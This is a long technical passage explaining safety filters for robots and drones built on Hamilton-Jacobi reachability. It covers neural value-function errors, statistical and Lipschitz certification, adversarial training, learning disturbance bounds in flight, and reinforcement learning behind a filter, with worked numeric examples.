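Reinforcement learning can in principle use a physical robot, but it needs examples of failure to learn where failures begin, so most of the training takes place in a simulator, which is also a model and has its own errors. Refining a grid brings its values closer to V, but any network may stop improving while its values are still wrong, and its loss doesn't show how large the error is at a particular state.

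Engineers can combine the methods. The car filter with eight state variables uses a reduced-order model, treats the missing forces as a disturbance, and computes V with the gradient-free solver. The solver works backward over 12 seconds in half-second stretches. Where good equations exist, current evidence favours this kind of training over reinforcement learning, though much of that evidence comes from the group that developed the solver. For a robot that stumbles, slips and touches the ground in ways that are hard to describe with equations, trial and error in a simulator may be the only practical choice.

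## What guarantee is left when the value function is a neural network?

The filter's safety proof uses the true value function V. A trained network supplies only an approximation, V_θ, whose sign may be wrong at some states. Engineers can recover part of the guarantee by changing how they train the network or by testing it afterwards, but the recovered guarantee is usually probabilistic.

### Too late or too early

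Suppose a robot approaches a wall at 2 m/s and needs 0.5 m to stop. If the network overestimates V by 0.2 m, the filter doesn't brake until the robot is 0.3 m away, when it can no longer avoid a collision. If the network underestimates V by 0.2 m, the filter brakes at 0.7 m and the robot stops 0.2 m short of the wall, which is safe but wastes space and time.

A low average error doesn't rule out dangerous overestimates. Suppose a network is accurate to 1 mm at 99% of states and overestimates V by 0.5 m at the rest. Its average error is only 6 mm. But if the bad 1% lies along the edge of the tube, the filter acts half a metre too late wherever it is needed.

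The training loss is even less informative when it measures violations of the Hamilton-Jacobi inequality, because those are not errors in V. If ∂V_θ/∂t + H is negative at some state, V_θ falls there even under the best control, so it can be higher than the margin the robot can keep. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the resulting error for networks that never exceed l. The overestimate is at most the fastest rate at which V_θ falls under best play, multiplied by the remaining time. At 0.1 m/s over a two-second game, it could reach 0.2 m. A finite number of samples can only estimate this rate, because it is the worst case over all states and times.

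DeepReach penalises positive and negative residuals of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation equally. Givens and colleagues instead train the network to satisfy ∂V_θ/∂t + H ≥ η, with a small positive margin η. Another loss term keeps V_θ as high as this condition allows, so that the network doesn't classify every state as unsafe. The exact solution of the altered problem is never above V and is at most η times the remaining time below it.

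A trained network only approximates that solution, so some overestimates can remain. But on four simulated systems with up to 13 state variables, the method marked fewer unsafe states as safe than DeepReach and MADR did. It also had the fewest collisions, though it intervened slightly more often.

### Raising the threshold

Calibration leaves the network as it is and makes the filter switch earlier, by an amount based on measured errors. Lin and colleagues did this for their four-legged robot. Their network predicts V from a lidar scan, a disturbance bound and the robot's position and heading. Because the underlying model has only three state variables, a grid solver could supply the correct values for comparison. They trained the network on 1,000 random obstacle layouts and kept another 100 for validation. The calibration then takes five steps:

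1. Draw N samples from the validation layouts.
2. For each one, compute the overestimate, V_θ − V.
3. Choose an acceptable violation rate p and a small probability β that the calibration itself may fail.
4. Find the largest k for which the sum over i from 0 to k of C(N,i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(N−i) is at most β. (C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N.)
5. Set the threshold δ so that only the k largest overestimates lie above it, and switch to the safe action when V_θ ≤ δ.

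The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the samples,

P(V_θ − V > δ) ≤ p.

To see why, let a share p of all overestimates exceed the level q. The threshold δ can be below q only if at most k of the N samples exceed q. The sum in step 4 is the probability of this, and the choice of k keeps it at or below β.

With 1,000 samples, p = 1% and β = 0.001, k is 1, so the threshold δ is the second-largest error. Lin and colleagues used ten million samples and β = 10⁻¹². At p = 1%, k is then about 97,800, close to the 100,000 samples that would exceed q on average. With a sample this large, β has almost no effect on δ, which is close to the ordinary 99th percentile of the errors.

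| Violation rate p | Threshold δ |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 m |
| 1% | 0.49 m |
| 0.1% | 0.99 m |

Each tenfold reduction in the violation rate roughly doubles the threshold, so a small share of the errors must be very large. Lin and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.49 m as a compromise. V can't exceed the distance to the nearest wall, so with this threshold even a perfect network would keep the filter on constantly in a corridor less than 0.98 m wide. With a threshold of 0.99 m, the same would happen in corridors narrower than 1.98 m. In very cluttered places, Lin and colleagues went back to the uncalibrated network, so they lost the bound where obstacles were closest.

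### What the 1% covers

The theorem bounds the share of states, drawn in the same way as the calibration samples, at which the network overestimates V by more than 0.49 m, but it doesn't bound the share of runs that end in a collision. If the filter checks ten times a second for 20 seconds, and each of the 200 checks has an independent 1% chance of a large overestimate, 87% of runs will contain at least one. Real errors are not independent, and many are harmless because they occur far from any obstacle. But a nominal controller that keeps pushing towards an obstacle will tend to get past the filter wherever the network overestimates V. The collision rate could therefore be well above or below 1%. In simulation, the robot still collided in up to 9% of runs with the calibrated filter, depending on the nominal controller.

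The ten million samples also came from only 100 obstacle layouts. Even if a network made no serious errors in 100 independently drawn layouts, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it makes them in fewer than about 3% of such layouts. The layouts contained up to ten round obstacles and no walls, so results from them are little evidence of how the network would perform in a corridor. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may not carry over from the validation data to the real world, and detecting unfamiliar scenes is a separate problem.

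Two other errors fall outside the theorem. The "true" V comes from a simple model with an assumed disturbance bound, so calibration can't reveal that the model is wrong. The theorem covers only the value, but the filter chooses its action from the slopes of V_θ. If the slopes are wrong, the filter can intervene in time and still steer the wrong way, even when the value is right.

### Testing the fallback in simulation

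Most robots that need a neural network have too many variables for a grid solver, so nobody can measure V_θ − V directly. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, test the network with simulated runs instead. They draw N states from the set the network marks as safe, let the learned fallback control the robot from each one, and count the number of runs that fail, k. If the sum in step 4 is at most β for this k, then with probability at least 1 − β, no more than a share p of the set is unsafe.

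The formula is the same because the two methods are closely related. The quadruped's calibration uses conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out examples to bound errors on new ones. Lin and Bansal prove that the standard form of conformal prediction reduces to scenario optimisation, the sampling method from control theory that their test is based on.

This approach tests the value function and the fallback together. If the fallback avoids failure throughout a run, the starting state was safe for at least that long, but a failed run may only mean that the fallback is poor.

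The main drawback is the amount of simulation required. With β set to 10⁻¹⁶, as in Lin and Bansal's work, guaranteeing that 99.999% of the set is safe takes about 3.7 million runs with no failures. On a nine-variable collision-avoidance problem with three cars, an earlier version of the method, which allowed no failures, could certify a safe set with a volume of 0.56. Allowing some failures raised the volume to 0.81 but lowered the guarantee from 99.999% to 99.974%. This makes the permitted unsafe share 26 times as large, although Lin and Bansal call the decrease in safety small.

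They also retrained the network on the simulated outcomes, weighting overestimates a thousand times as heavily as underestimates. For a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, the original network had no usable safe set at the 99.99% level. After retraining, the certified volume was 0.19. The gains were much smaller where the original network already worked well. For the three cars, the volume rose from 0.782 to 0.80.

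A guarantee that a given share of the set is safe can understate the risk at the set's edge, where the filter switches to the fallback controller. Suppose every switch happens in a thin layer that makes up 1% of the set. If 99.974% of the set is guaranteed safe, the remaining 0.026% could all lie in that layer, and 2.6% of the layer would then be unsafe.

The 2023 method also leaves out worst-case disturbances. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) adds them by calculating how far any allowed disturbance could push the robot from its simulated path, then requiring enough clearance to cover that distance. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) samples complete runs, each with a random starting state and sequence of disturbances. The result comes closer to the failure rate an operator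 wants to know, but it depends on the real disturbances having the same distribution as the simulated ones.

### Certifying a neighbourhood

A deterministic guarantee is possible if the equations of motion are known. In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) certify that a robot can reach a target set without failing on the way, under any disturbance within a given bound. They use the learned controller only to generate candidate actions, so the certificate holds even if training went badly.

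Their faster method simulates the controller from one state without disturbances and records its actions. It then uses a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit L on how much one step of the motion can stretch the gap between two states. If another run starts within a distance r of the first, uses the same actions and meets disturbances that add at most D to the gap per step, then after t steps the gap is at most

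Lᵗ · r + (1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹) · D.

At each step, the method subtracts the most that this gap could reduce the margin. If the resulting margins are positive up to a step at which every possible run is inside the target, the whole neighbourhood is safe.

With L = 1.1, r = 0.1 m and D = 0.01 m, the gap grows to 0.74 m after 15 steps and 3.4 m after 30. The check is also more cautious because the recorded actions never correct for a disturbance. A slower method uses second-order cone programming, a type of convex optimisation, to search a tighter set of possible paths. Li and colleagues ran both methods at about 10 checks per second.

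They also changed the value function that the network learns. With r(x) now standing for a function that is positive inside the target, their update is

V(x) = min{l(x), max{r(x), γ · max over u of min over d of V(next state)}}.

The discount γ only scales future values, so in the exact solution, V is positive exactly where the robot can reach the target safely. This removes the bias from mixing in the present margin. If γL is below 1, V is also continuous, which makes it easier for a network to learn. But a low γ makes distant successes hard to recognise. With γ = 0.95, a margin of 0.5 m reached after 100 steps counts for 3 mm, which a small network error could turn negative.

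Li and colleagues tested the method on a 12-variable problem in which one drone overtakes another on the way through a gate. In simulation, the learned controller succeeded from 88.9% of random starting states in the set it had marked as safe, and from 100% of those in the certified set. Real drones succeeded from all 50 certified starting states tested, not counting a few crashes that Li and colleagues attributed to low batteries and motion-tracking failures. The model doesn't include such faults, so no certificate of this kind covers them.

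The certificate applies only until the robot reaches the target, so a safety filter again needs a target where the robot can stay safe. Checking one neighbourhood is quick even with many variables, but the number of neighbourhoods needed to cover a whole region grows exponentially, so the method is most practical when the robot checks only its current surroundings. *From Global to Local* (2026) replaces the worst-case gap with one estimated from samples, which brings back a small probability of marking an unsafe state as safe.

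### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training makes the fallback more robust but doesn't certify it. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) trains the controller against an adversary, a network that chooses the disturbances. It updates the adversary more often than the controller so that the adversary can adapt to the current controller. The controller also trains against earlier adversaries, which discourages it from specialising against the latest one.

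One test of the method used a simulated car with five state variables, few enough for a grid solver to compute the correct answer. As the worst-case disturbances grew stronger, controllers trained without disturbances or with random ones soon began to fail. The controller trained against the strongest adversary performed nearly as well as the optimal one.

The learned controller failed from 10.4% of the states in which the optimal controller could have stayed safe. The safety critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4% and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4%, so most of its errors were cautious. A weak adversary is more dangerous than a weak controller because it can miss the disturbance that would cause a crash. Simulations with the learned adversary marked as safe 12% of the states from which the controller failed under the true worst disturbance. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that a modified version of this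 adversarial training converges locally to an equilibrium of the game, but a local equilibrium need not include the worst possible disturbance.

The car example also shows that the share of states a critic misjudges can understate how often a filter fails. The critic's false-safe rate was 1.4%, but a filter that relied on its sign failed in 6% of runs against the worst-case disturbance. Simulating the fallback against the learned adversary at run time reduced this to 1%, and checking it against every disturbance within the bound prevented all failures. Only this last filter is proven safe, and the proof covers a fixed number of steps unless the robot can reach a region where it is known to stay safe. Raising the critic's threshold from 0 to 0.05 also prevented every failure in the test, but Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac had to tune that number by hand, which is hard to do before deployment.

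## How conservative is the filter, and what makes it less so?

A higher threshold makes a learned filter safer but also more *conservative*, meaning that it blocks more actions that would have done no harm. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* calls a filter perfect if it intervenes when, and only when, the nominal action would take the robot out of the largest possible safe set.

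For most robots that set is unknown, so nobody can count the unnecessary interventions directly. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, use a definition that a computer can test. Their filter predicts where the nominal action would lead, simulates N possible action sequences from there, and overrides the action only if every sequence ends in failure. They call the filter ε-restrictive if, whenever it intervenes, a randomly drawn sequence would have had at most an ε probability of being safe. If 1% of the sequences were safe, 500 independent draws would all miss them less than 0.7% of the time. The result depends on how the filter draws its sequences, and the filter can still miss a narrow escape route that the sampler rarely tries. Park and colleagues therefore use a sampler that pushes its samples apart to cover separate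 routes, such as left and right of an obstacle.

On working robots, engineers use simpler measures of conservatism: how often the filter activates, how fast the robot moves, how often it completes its task, and how large the safe set is.

### Where the excess comes from

An exact filter is the least conservative safe filter possible for its model. Any filter that allows an action the exact one blocks is unsafe for that model, because the action can lead to a state with V ≤ 0. This concerns only when a filter intervenes, not how strongly.

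Unnecessary interventions by an exact filter must then come from a gap between the model and the real robot. The real disturbance may be milder than the worst case, or the model may leave out something the robot can do. Practical filters also intervene unnecessarily because designers add safety margins and because a learned value often describes a particular fallback policy instead of the best one. A crude model usually makes the filter more conservative by requiring a larger disturbance bound. For example, the legs' 0.1-second response time required a bound so large that the worst-case disturbance cancelled the brakes.

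### What a larger bound costs

In the wall example, a disturbance that can push the robot towards the wall with acceleration d leaves only a − d of braking. The stopping distance becomes v²/(2(a − d)), and the highest safe speed at distance x is √(2(a − d)x). With a = 4 m/s²:

| Assumed push d | Stopping distance at 2 m/s | Highest safe speed 1 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 0.50 m | 2.8 m/s |
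| 1 m/s² | 0.67 m | 2.4 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 1.0 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 2.0 m | 1.4 m/s |
| 3.9 m/s² | 20 m | 0.45 m/s |

Raising the assumed push from 0 to 1 m/s² adds 17 cm to the stopping distance, while raising it from 2 to 3 m/s² adds a metre. At d = 4 m/s², every state in which the robot is moving toward the wall is unsafe. Above that, the safe set is empty because the adversary can push a stationary robot into the wall from any distance. Tightening the bound on the push therefore helps most when the bound is close to the robot's maximum braking deceleration.

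The activation rate may not reflect this conservatism at all. Suppose two robots start 2 metres from the wall and coast towards it at 2 m/s, and nothing pushes them. The first has a least-restrictive filter computed for d = 0. It coasts for 0.75 seconds, then brakes fully for 0.5 seconds and stops at the wall, so its filter is active 40% of the time.

The second robot's filter assumes a push of d = 3 m/s² and brakes immediately. Because the push doesn't come, braking raises V above zero, the filter releases the brakes, and V falls again. This rapid switching slows the robot by 1 m/s² on average, so it takes 2 seconds to arrive. It needs a total of only 0.5 seconds of full braking to stop, so the filter is active 25% of the time. This filter is more conservative than the first robot's but has a lower activation rate, and its extra conservatism is visible only in the journey time.

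### The value of one policy

Write V^π(x) for the smallest margin that a policy π guarantees from state x against the worst disturbance. Against any disturbance strategy,

V^π(x) ≤ the margin π achieves ≤ the margin the best response achieves.

For the worst strategy, the last of these is V(x), so V^π(x) ≤ V(x).

An accurate policy-conditioned value therefore errs only on the side of caution. If the fallback brakes at half strength, V^π = x − v²/4 in the wall example, and at 2 m/s the filter intervenes 1 metre from the wall instead of half a metre. If the fallback only coasts, V^π classifies every state moving toward the wall as unsafe.

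The attraction is that V^π is easier to compute. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives its recursion, which in the signs used here is

V^π(x) = min{l(x), V^π(next state under π)}.

Learning the value of a given policy π, written V^π, involves no search for the best action, and *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) argues that it can be more stable than learning a value while also searching for the best policy. The paper proves that, for robots without disturbances, a smooth filter built on V^π keeps the robot safe from at least every state where π alone would keep it safe.

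The filter may do better than π, because the slopes of V^π can point to actions that π doesn't use. With the half-strength policy, braking at rate b changes V^π at a rate of −v + (v/2)·b. This is zero at b = 2 m/s² and positive at b = 4 m/s², so a filter that follows the slopes will brake harder than π. This lets So and colleagues improve the policy in rounds by learning V^π, building a filter on it, treating the filtered controller as the new π, and repeating.

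On a system with the same dynamics as the wall example, two rounds recovered almost the whole true safe set. In a harder simulation, two quadcopters with 12 state variables between them had to stay in communication range and avoid a faster obstacle. The starting policy flew in circles and ignored both requirements. After two rounds, the share of unsafe starting states was close to zero, 90% lower than with the next-best method. So and colleagues stress that a trained network gives no guarantee until someone verifies it. Their method also assumes an accurate model.

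If π is instead the nominal controller itself, following it never lowers V^π, because V^π already accounts for everything the controller will do. The filter in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) therefore stays off throughout the safe set while the robot follows its usual motion, even close to an obstacle. It acts if a push drives the robot to the edge of the safe set. However, V^π is specific to one controller, so each new task requires recomputing it.

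### Cheap and expensive margins

Two margins that prevent the same collisions can differ in how often they make the filter intervene. Givens and colleagues compared a margin built into training with the usual approach of raising the threshold. In a simulated pursuit with three state variables, a filter using an ordinary DeepReach network intervened in 5.4% of steps, and 4.6% of runs ended in a collision. With the trained-in margin, the filter intervened in 5.5% of steps and no run ended in a collision. DeepReach and MADR could also reach zero collisions with a higher threshold, but only by intervening 60 to 80% more often. A higher threshold moves the whole edge of the tube outward, including the parts the network already had right.

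The advantage varied by problem. When Givens and colleagues set each method's threshold to miss at most 1% of the unsafe states, their tube was 2% larger than the exact one and DeepReach's was 4% larger. On a six-variable version of the problem, the two methods' tubes were almost the same size. On a quadrotor with 13 variables, the new method reduced collisions from 8.1% to 5.2% of runs but raised the intervention rate from 0.6% to 1.4% of steps.

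Some of the conservatism a margin adds protects against a wrong model. When Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the filter assumed, the collision rate held steady until the mismatch was about as large as the training margin, then rose. Larger margins tolerated larger mismatches, but as the margin grew, the overlap between the learned tube and the true one fell roughly in proportion. Whether a margin is excessive therefore depends on how wrong the model is, and a designer can learn that only by measuring the robot.

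### Learning the bound in flight

A designer who must choose one disturbance bound before the first flight has good reason to choose a large one. Akametalu and colleagues replaced the guess with measurements in 2014, and Fisac and colleagues later extended their method. Both treat the disturbance as an unknown but fixed function of the state, d(x). A drone's lift might change near the floor, for instance, in the same way each time it flies there. The method has four steps:

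1. During flight, subtract the acceleration that the model predicts from the acceleration the robot actually has. The difference is a noisy sample of d(x).
2. Fit a *Gaussian process* to the samples. This statistical model assumes that similar states have similar disturbances. For every state, visited or not, it gives an estimate m(x) and a standard deviation σ(x).
3. Set the bound at each state to the range m(x) ± 1.96σ(x), which should contain the true disturbance with 95% probability.
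4. Recompute V on the grid with the new bound and load the new table into the filter.

The Gaussian process gives a tight bound on the disturbance only near states the robot has visited. Suppose it starts with a standard deviation of 1 m/s² everywhere, so the bound is ±1.96 m/s². The robot then measures a disturbance of 0.5 m/s² at one state, with a noise of 0.1 m/s². The bound at that state becomes 0.50 ± 0.20 m/s². At a state whose disturbance has a correlation of 0.5 with the first, it becomes 0.25 ± 1.70 m/s², and far away it is still ±1.96 m/s².

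The disturbance bound also doesn't have to be centred on zero. In the wall example, a known push of 0.5 ± 0.2 m/s² gives a stopping distance of 0.61 m at 2 m/s, compared with 0.8 m for a bound of ±1.5 m/s².

Recomputing V took about two seconds for a drone model with two state variables, and the old table of values can be wrong until the new one is ready. The filter therefore also intervenes when new measurements don't fit the model. In the 2014 version, Akametalu and colleagues score each measured disturbance from 1 at the centre of the bound to 0 at its edge. If the score drops to 0.1, the filter raises its switching threshold to the current value of V, so the robot can't go any closer to failure.

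Reacting early matters because the disturbance bound has to hold on only one contour of V between the robot and failure. If the robot reacts at V = 0.5 m, that can be any contour from 0.5 down to 0, but if it waits until V = 0, the bound must hold on that contour.

Fisac and colleagues replaced the score with a probability. As measurements arrive, they update the Gaussian process and calculate how likely it is that the true disturbance at the current state lies within the bound used for V. The fallback takes over if this probability drops below a threshold, and the nominal controller resumes when it recovers. They also derived a stronger test, based on the probability that the bound holds along an entire contour. But the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 sample points, so they used the local test on the drone, which gives no guarantee for the rest of the flight.

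### The drone tests

In the first test by Akametalu and colleagues, a quadrotor had to stay between 0.5 and 2.8 metres above the floor while following a 60-second path designed to break those limits. It flew once with a cautious bound, then again with a bound learned from the first flight. The learned bound was too small in places. Five seconds into the second flight, the measurements approached the bound and the filter shrank the safe set. It did so several more times before the quadrotor landed safely. The next safe set, computed with the additional data, was larger than the first and smaller than the second.

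Akametalu and colleagues then gave the drone an initial bound ten times smaller than the cautious one, too small to cover the real disturbance. With a standard reachability filter, the drone hit the ground twice. With the online check, the filter detected the error immediately and kept raising its threshold until the drone retreated to the safest state in the table, where it waited for a new bound. They concede that this looks restrictive, but the model was wrong everywhere and the drone had crashed without the check.

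Fisac and colleagues started a quadrotor in mid-air with every adjustable gain in its learning controller set to zero, so it couldn't fly. The failure set was the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres, and the filter assumed a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s². The controller had to alternate between heights of 1.5 and 0.1 metres. The drone fell to the edge of the safe set, where the filter applied full thrust and held it just above the floor. After about 40 seconds the controller managed to climb, and after 60 it roughly followed the path. The drone never crashed, but the filter kept intervening on fast descents because its cautious bound allowed for a collision that the real drone might have avoided.

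The second flight started with the same bound but let the filter learn a better one. After 10 seconds of data and 2 seconds of computation, the filter switched to a much larger safe set, which was too permissive. Measurements soon reduced the filter's confidence, and it repeatedly kept the drone from going low. A bound based on 20 seconds of data gave a safe set of intermediate size. After that, the filter never intervened for lack of confidence, and the drone followed its path through states that the original bound had ruled out.

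The third test used a lighter drone and a fixed bound of ±2 m/s², well above the model's normal error. About 45 seconds into the flight, a fan on the floor began blowing across the drone and slightly upward. The drone had to use some of its control authority to stay level in the airflow, which disturbed its vertical motion, most of all near the floor. Without the online check, it struck the ground repeatedly. With the check, the filter detected the mismatch, and the drone stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

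The fan test is the most informative because the bound was cautious and still failed when conditions changed. But all of the tests were a few flights by drones moving up and down in a motion-capture laboratory, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it would fail.

### When the learned bound is wrong

A learned bound may be too small near the edge of the safe set, where the robot most needs it, because a working filter keeps the robot away from the edge and few measurements come from there. The 95% probability also applies to each state separately, so the chance that the bound holds at every point of a contour can be much lower.

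The Gaussian process can also be too confident. Its standard deviation depends on settings called hyperparameters, such as how far apart two states can be and still have similar disturbances. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, object that leading methods assume these settings are known, when they generally aren't. Fisac and colleagues chose theirs to fit the flight data. If the fitted distance is too long, the model will be confident about states the robot has never visited.

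Bounds with a stricter guarantee exist, but Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe note in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) that they have been too conservative to use. Engineers often replace them with rules of thumb and lose the guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues propose rigorous bounds that are much less conservative. When the model's settings are unknown, Capone and colleagues estimate a range of plausible ones from the data instead of using a single best fit.

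Fisac and colleagues respond by monitoring confidence during the flight, so the first bound doesn't have to be right. This works if the warning comes early enough. Suppose the robot approaching the wall at 2 m/s has learned a bound of 1 m/s² and is 0.7 metres away when a push of 3 m/s² begins. It now needs 2 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall at about 1.6 m/s even if the filter detects the change instantly. If the push had grown gradually, starting when the robot was 3 metres away, the same check could have stopped it in time. The fan's effect also grew as the drone descended, which gave the filter a warning.

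### A bound that can grow

Recomputing V during flight is practical only for simple models. A neural network can instead take the disturbance bound as an extra input, so the filter can use a new estimate immediately. Lin and colleagues do this for a four-legged robot, and *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* does the same with road friction for a car. But a value computed for calm air assumes the air will stay calm wherever the robot goes next.

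Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *From Space to Time*, compute V for a disturbance bound that grows over time. A drone flying from still air into a windy street meets stronger wind each second, so the filter can treat a change over space as a change over time. It measures the current disturbance and how fast it is increasing, then assumes the disturbance will keep growing at that rate until it reaches a known maximum. A disturbance of 1 m/s² that grows by 0.5 m/s² each second would reach a maximum of 3 m/s² in 4 seconds. The filter lets the drone continue only if it can return within those 4 seconds to a region that is safe even in the worst wind, such as the open air above the rooftops.

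The test simulated a drone visiting ten goals among buildings, with wind that strengthened towards the street. The drone received a wind measurement four times a second and adjusted its controls 40 times a second. Each row covers 50 flights, and the distance is the average of the closest approaches to the goals.

| Filter | Flights with a safety violation | Distance from goals |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound everywhere | 0% | 1.95 |
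| Bound switched to the current wind | 96% | 1.09 |
| Growing bound, V from a grid | 2% | 0.78 |
| Growing bound, V from a neural network | 34% | 1.02 |

With the worst-case filter, the drone was perfectly safe but often never left its starting region. When the filter used the current wind instead of the worst case, the drone got closer to its goals but nearly always failed, on average after 415 of the 1,000 control steps. The growing bound removed almost all of those failures and brought the drone closest to the goals. The neural-network version did much worse than the grid version. Many of its violations happened where there was no wind, so errors in the learned value reduced its safety more than the adaptive bound did.

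Small physical drones crashed in four of five flights with the filter that switched to the current disturbance, and in none with the filter that used a growing bound. Tonkens and colleagues simulated the wind in these flights by altering the measured positions, because real gusts are uneven and the drones are sensitive to them. Their method is still somewhat conservative because it uses a single time variable to represent wind that changes differently in each direction. It also relies on accurate estimates of the wind and its rate of change.

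## Does the filter hold back a controller that is still learning?

A filter can run while the nominal controller is still learning, as it did on the drone that learned to fly without crashing. But the filter interferes with trial and error. It may keep the learner out of useful states, and it changes the training data because the robot often takes a different action from the one the learner proposed. The learner may also come to rely on the filter and keep proposing dangerous actions that the filter always corrects. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, many researchers believe this interference limits how good the controller can become.

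### Crediting the proposed action or the executed one

Suppose the learner proposes coasting, the filter brakes instead, and the robot earns a reward. The training algorithm has to credit that reward to some action. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared four ways of recording such a step:

- the proposed action;
- the proposed action, with a penalty for triggering the filter;
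- the executed action;
- two records, one of the executed action and one of the proposed action with the penalty.

Logging the executed action accurately records what happened. But *on-policy* algorithms are designed for data in which the current policy chose every action, so they can learn incorrectly from this record. *Off-policy* algorithms can also learn from another controller's actions.

Krasowski and colleagues trained five algorithms, ten times each, to stabilise a simulated drone. Recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Recording the executed action helped when the filter chose the nearest safe action, but did harm when it substituted a random safe one.

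In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) explain why the penalty helps. In the wall example, a robot 1 metre from the wall and approaching at 2 m/s must use at least 75% of full braking under the blending filter with γ = 1. If the learner proposes 0%, 30% or 70%, the filter applies 75% and the robot gets the same reward, so the learner can't tell these proposals apart. Markgraf and colleagues call this problem *action aliasing*. If 85% braking would earn more, a learner that proposes 30% gets no sign that it should brake harder.

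Crediting the executed action doesn't solve this. The filter then becomes the last layer of the policy network, and training depends on how a small change in the proposal would change the executed action. Between 0 and 75%, such a change has no effect, so the learner still has no slope to follow. Crediting the proposed action works better in practice because errors in the network that predicts future reward usually create some slope.

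Markgraf and colleagues compared crediting the proposed action with crediting the executed action on a pendulum, a drone, a navigation task and a building's energy system. With an off-policy algorithm, the two methods performed about equally on the pendulum. On the other three tasks, crediting the proposed action was clearly better, and several runs that credited the executed action never converged. With an on-policy algorithm whose critic scores only states, the two methods produce identical updates.

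A penalty proportional to the squared correction restores the missing slope. With a weight of 1, proposals of 0%, 30% and 70% receive penalties of about 0.56, 0.20 and 0.003, so the learner moves towards 75%. With remedies like this, crediting the executed action worked as well as or better than crediting the proposed one, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The penalty also changes the goal, and it slightly reduced the on-policy algorithm's performance on the navigation task, where the best route runs close to obstacles.

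### Why the best safe policy survives

The main theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* concerns the paper's perfect filter, which changes an action only if it could take the robot out of the largest possible safe set. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the robot in that set. When the learner proposes action u in state x, the filter applies the action φ(x,u), which is always safe and equals u whenever u is safe.

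The theorem also assumes that every training run starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the robot's dynamics, the rewards and the filter don't change over time. It then makes three claims:

1. The robot stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever algorithm it uses.
2. An algorithm that provably converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges behind the filter.
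3. If the learned policy comes within ε of the best possible return behind the filter, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best policy that never fails.

The proof of the third claim compares two recursions. Let W(x) be the best total reward the robot can expect from state x, with future rewards discounted by γ. Behind the filter,

W(x) = max over all u of [reward for φ(x,u) + γ · expected W(next state)].

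For a learner that may choose only safe actions,

W(x) = max over safe u of [reward for u + γ · expected W(next state)].

The values of φ(x,u) over all possible proposals u are exactly the safe actions, so the two maxima are equal. Both recursions are contractions, so each has only one solution, and the two solutions are the same.

An example shows why the filter's choice of substitute doesn't matter. Suppose a robot has four possible commands, the first two of which are unsafe, and the filter replaces any command it rejects with full braking. Each command's score is its total future reward.

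| Command | Score if executed | Score behind a perfect filter | Score if the filter also rejects 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Brake at 50% | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Brake at 80% | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Brake fully | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With the perfect filter, the controller's best score is 6, which is also the best score among the safe commands. The overcautious filter lowers the controller's best score to 3.

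The theorem also addresses the concern about states that the filter keeps the controller from visiting. A perfect filter blocks only states outside the largest safe set, which the best policy that never fails would never visit anyway. A policy that accepts a small risk of crashing might still get more reward.

The theorem describes the end result of learning, but not how long learning takes. Action aliasing can slow a learner down even though the best policy is still available. The second claim also requires the algorithm to meet its usual conditions while the filter is in place, such as trying enough different actions. Simple algorithms that store their values in a table can meet these conditions, but there is generally no proof that algorithms using large neural networks do.

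### Tests with a simulated car

The paper tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for comparing safe learning methods. A small two-wheeled car had to reach a goal among four pillars or drive quickly around a circle, without crossing a surrounding wall. The car's observations contained 72 numbers in the first task and 40 in the second. That is far too many to compute the safety value on a grid, so the paper used reinforcement learning to learn both the safety value and the fallback policy.

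One filter compared the learned value with a threshold. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback controller, and accepted the action only if the car could safely slow almost to a stop. The task controller learned with soft actor-critic, a common off-policy algorithm. The baselines were soft actor-critic without a filter and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations. Each unfiltered soft actor-critic run ended at the first violation. Each method had five training runs, with 100,000 steps for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task.

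The simulating filter allowed no violations in either task, and the threshold filter allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. On the goal task, both filtered controllers earned as much reward as unfiltered soft actor-critic, while CPO earned much less in the same number of steps and caught up only with longer training. On the circle task, the controller with the simulating filter learned fastest and earned the most reward. Driving fast near a wall causes many crashes, and the filter probably kept the learner from wasting time on them.

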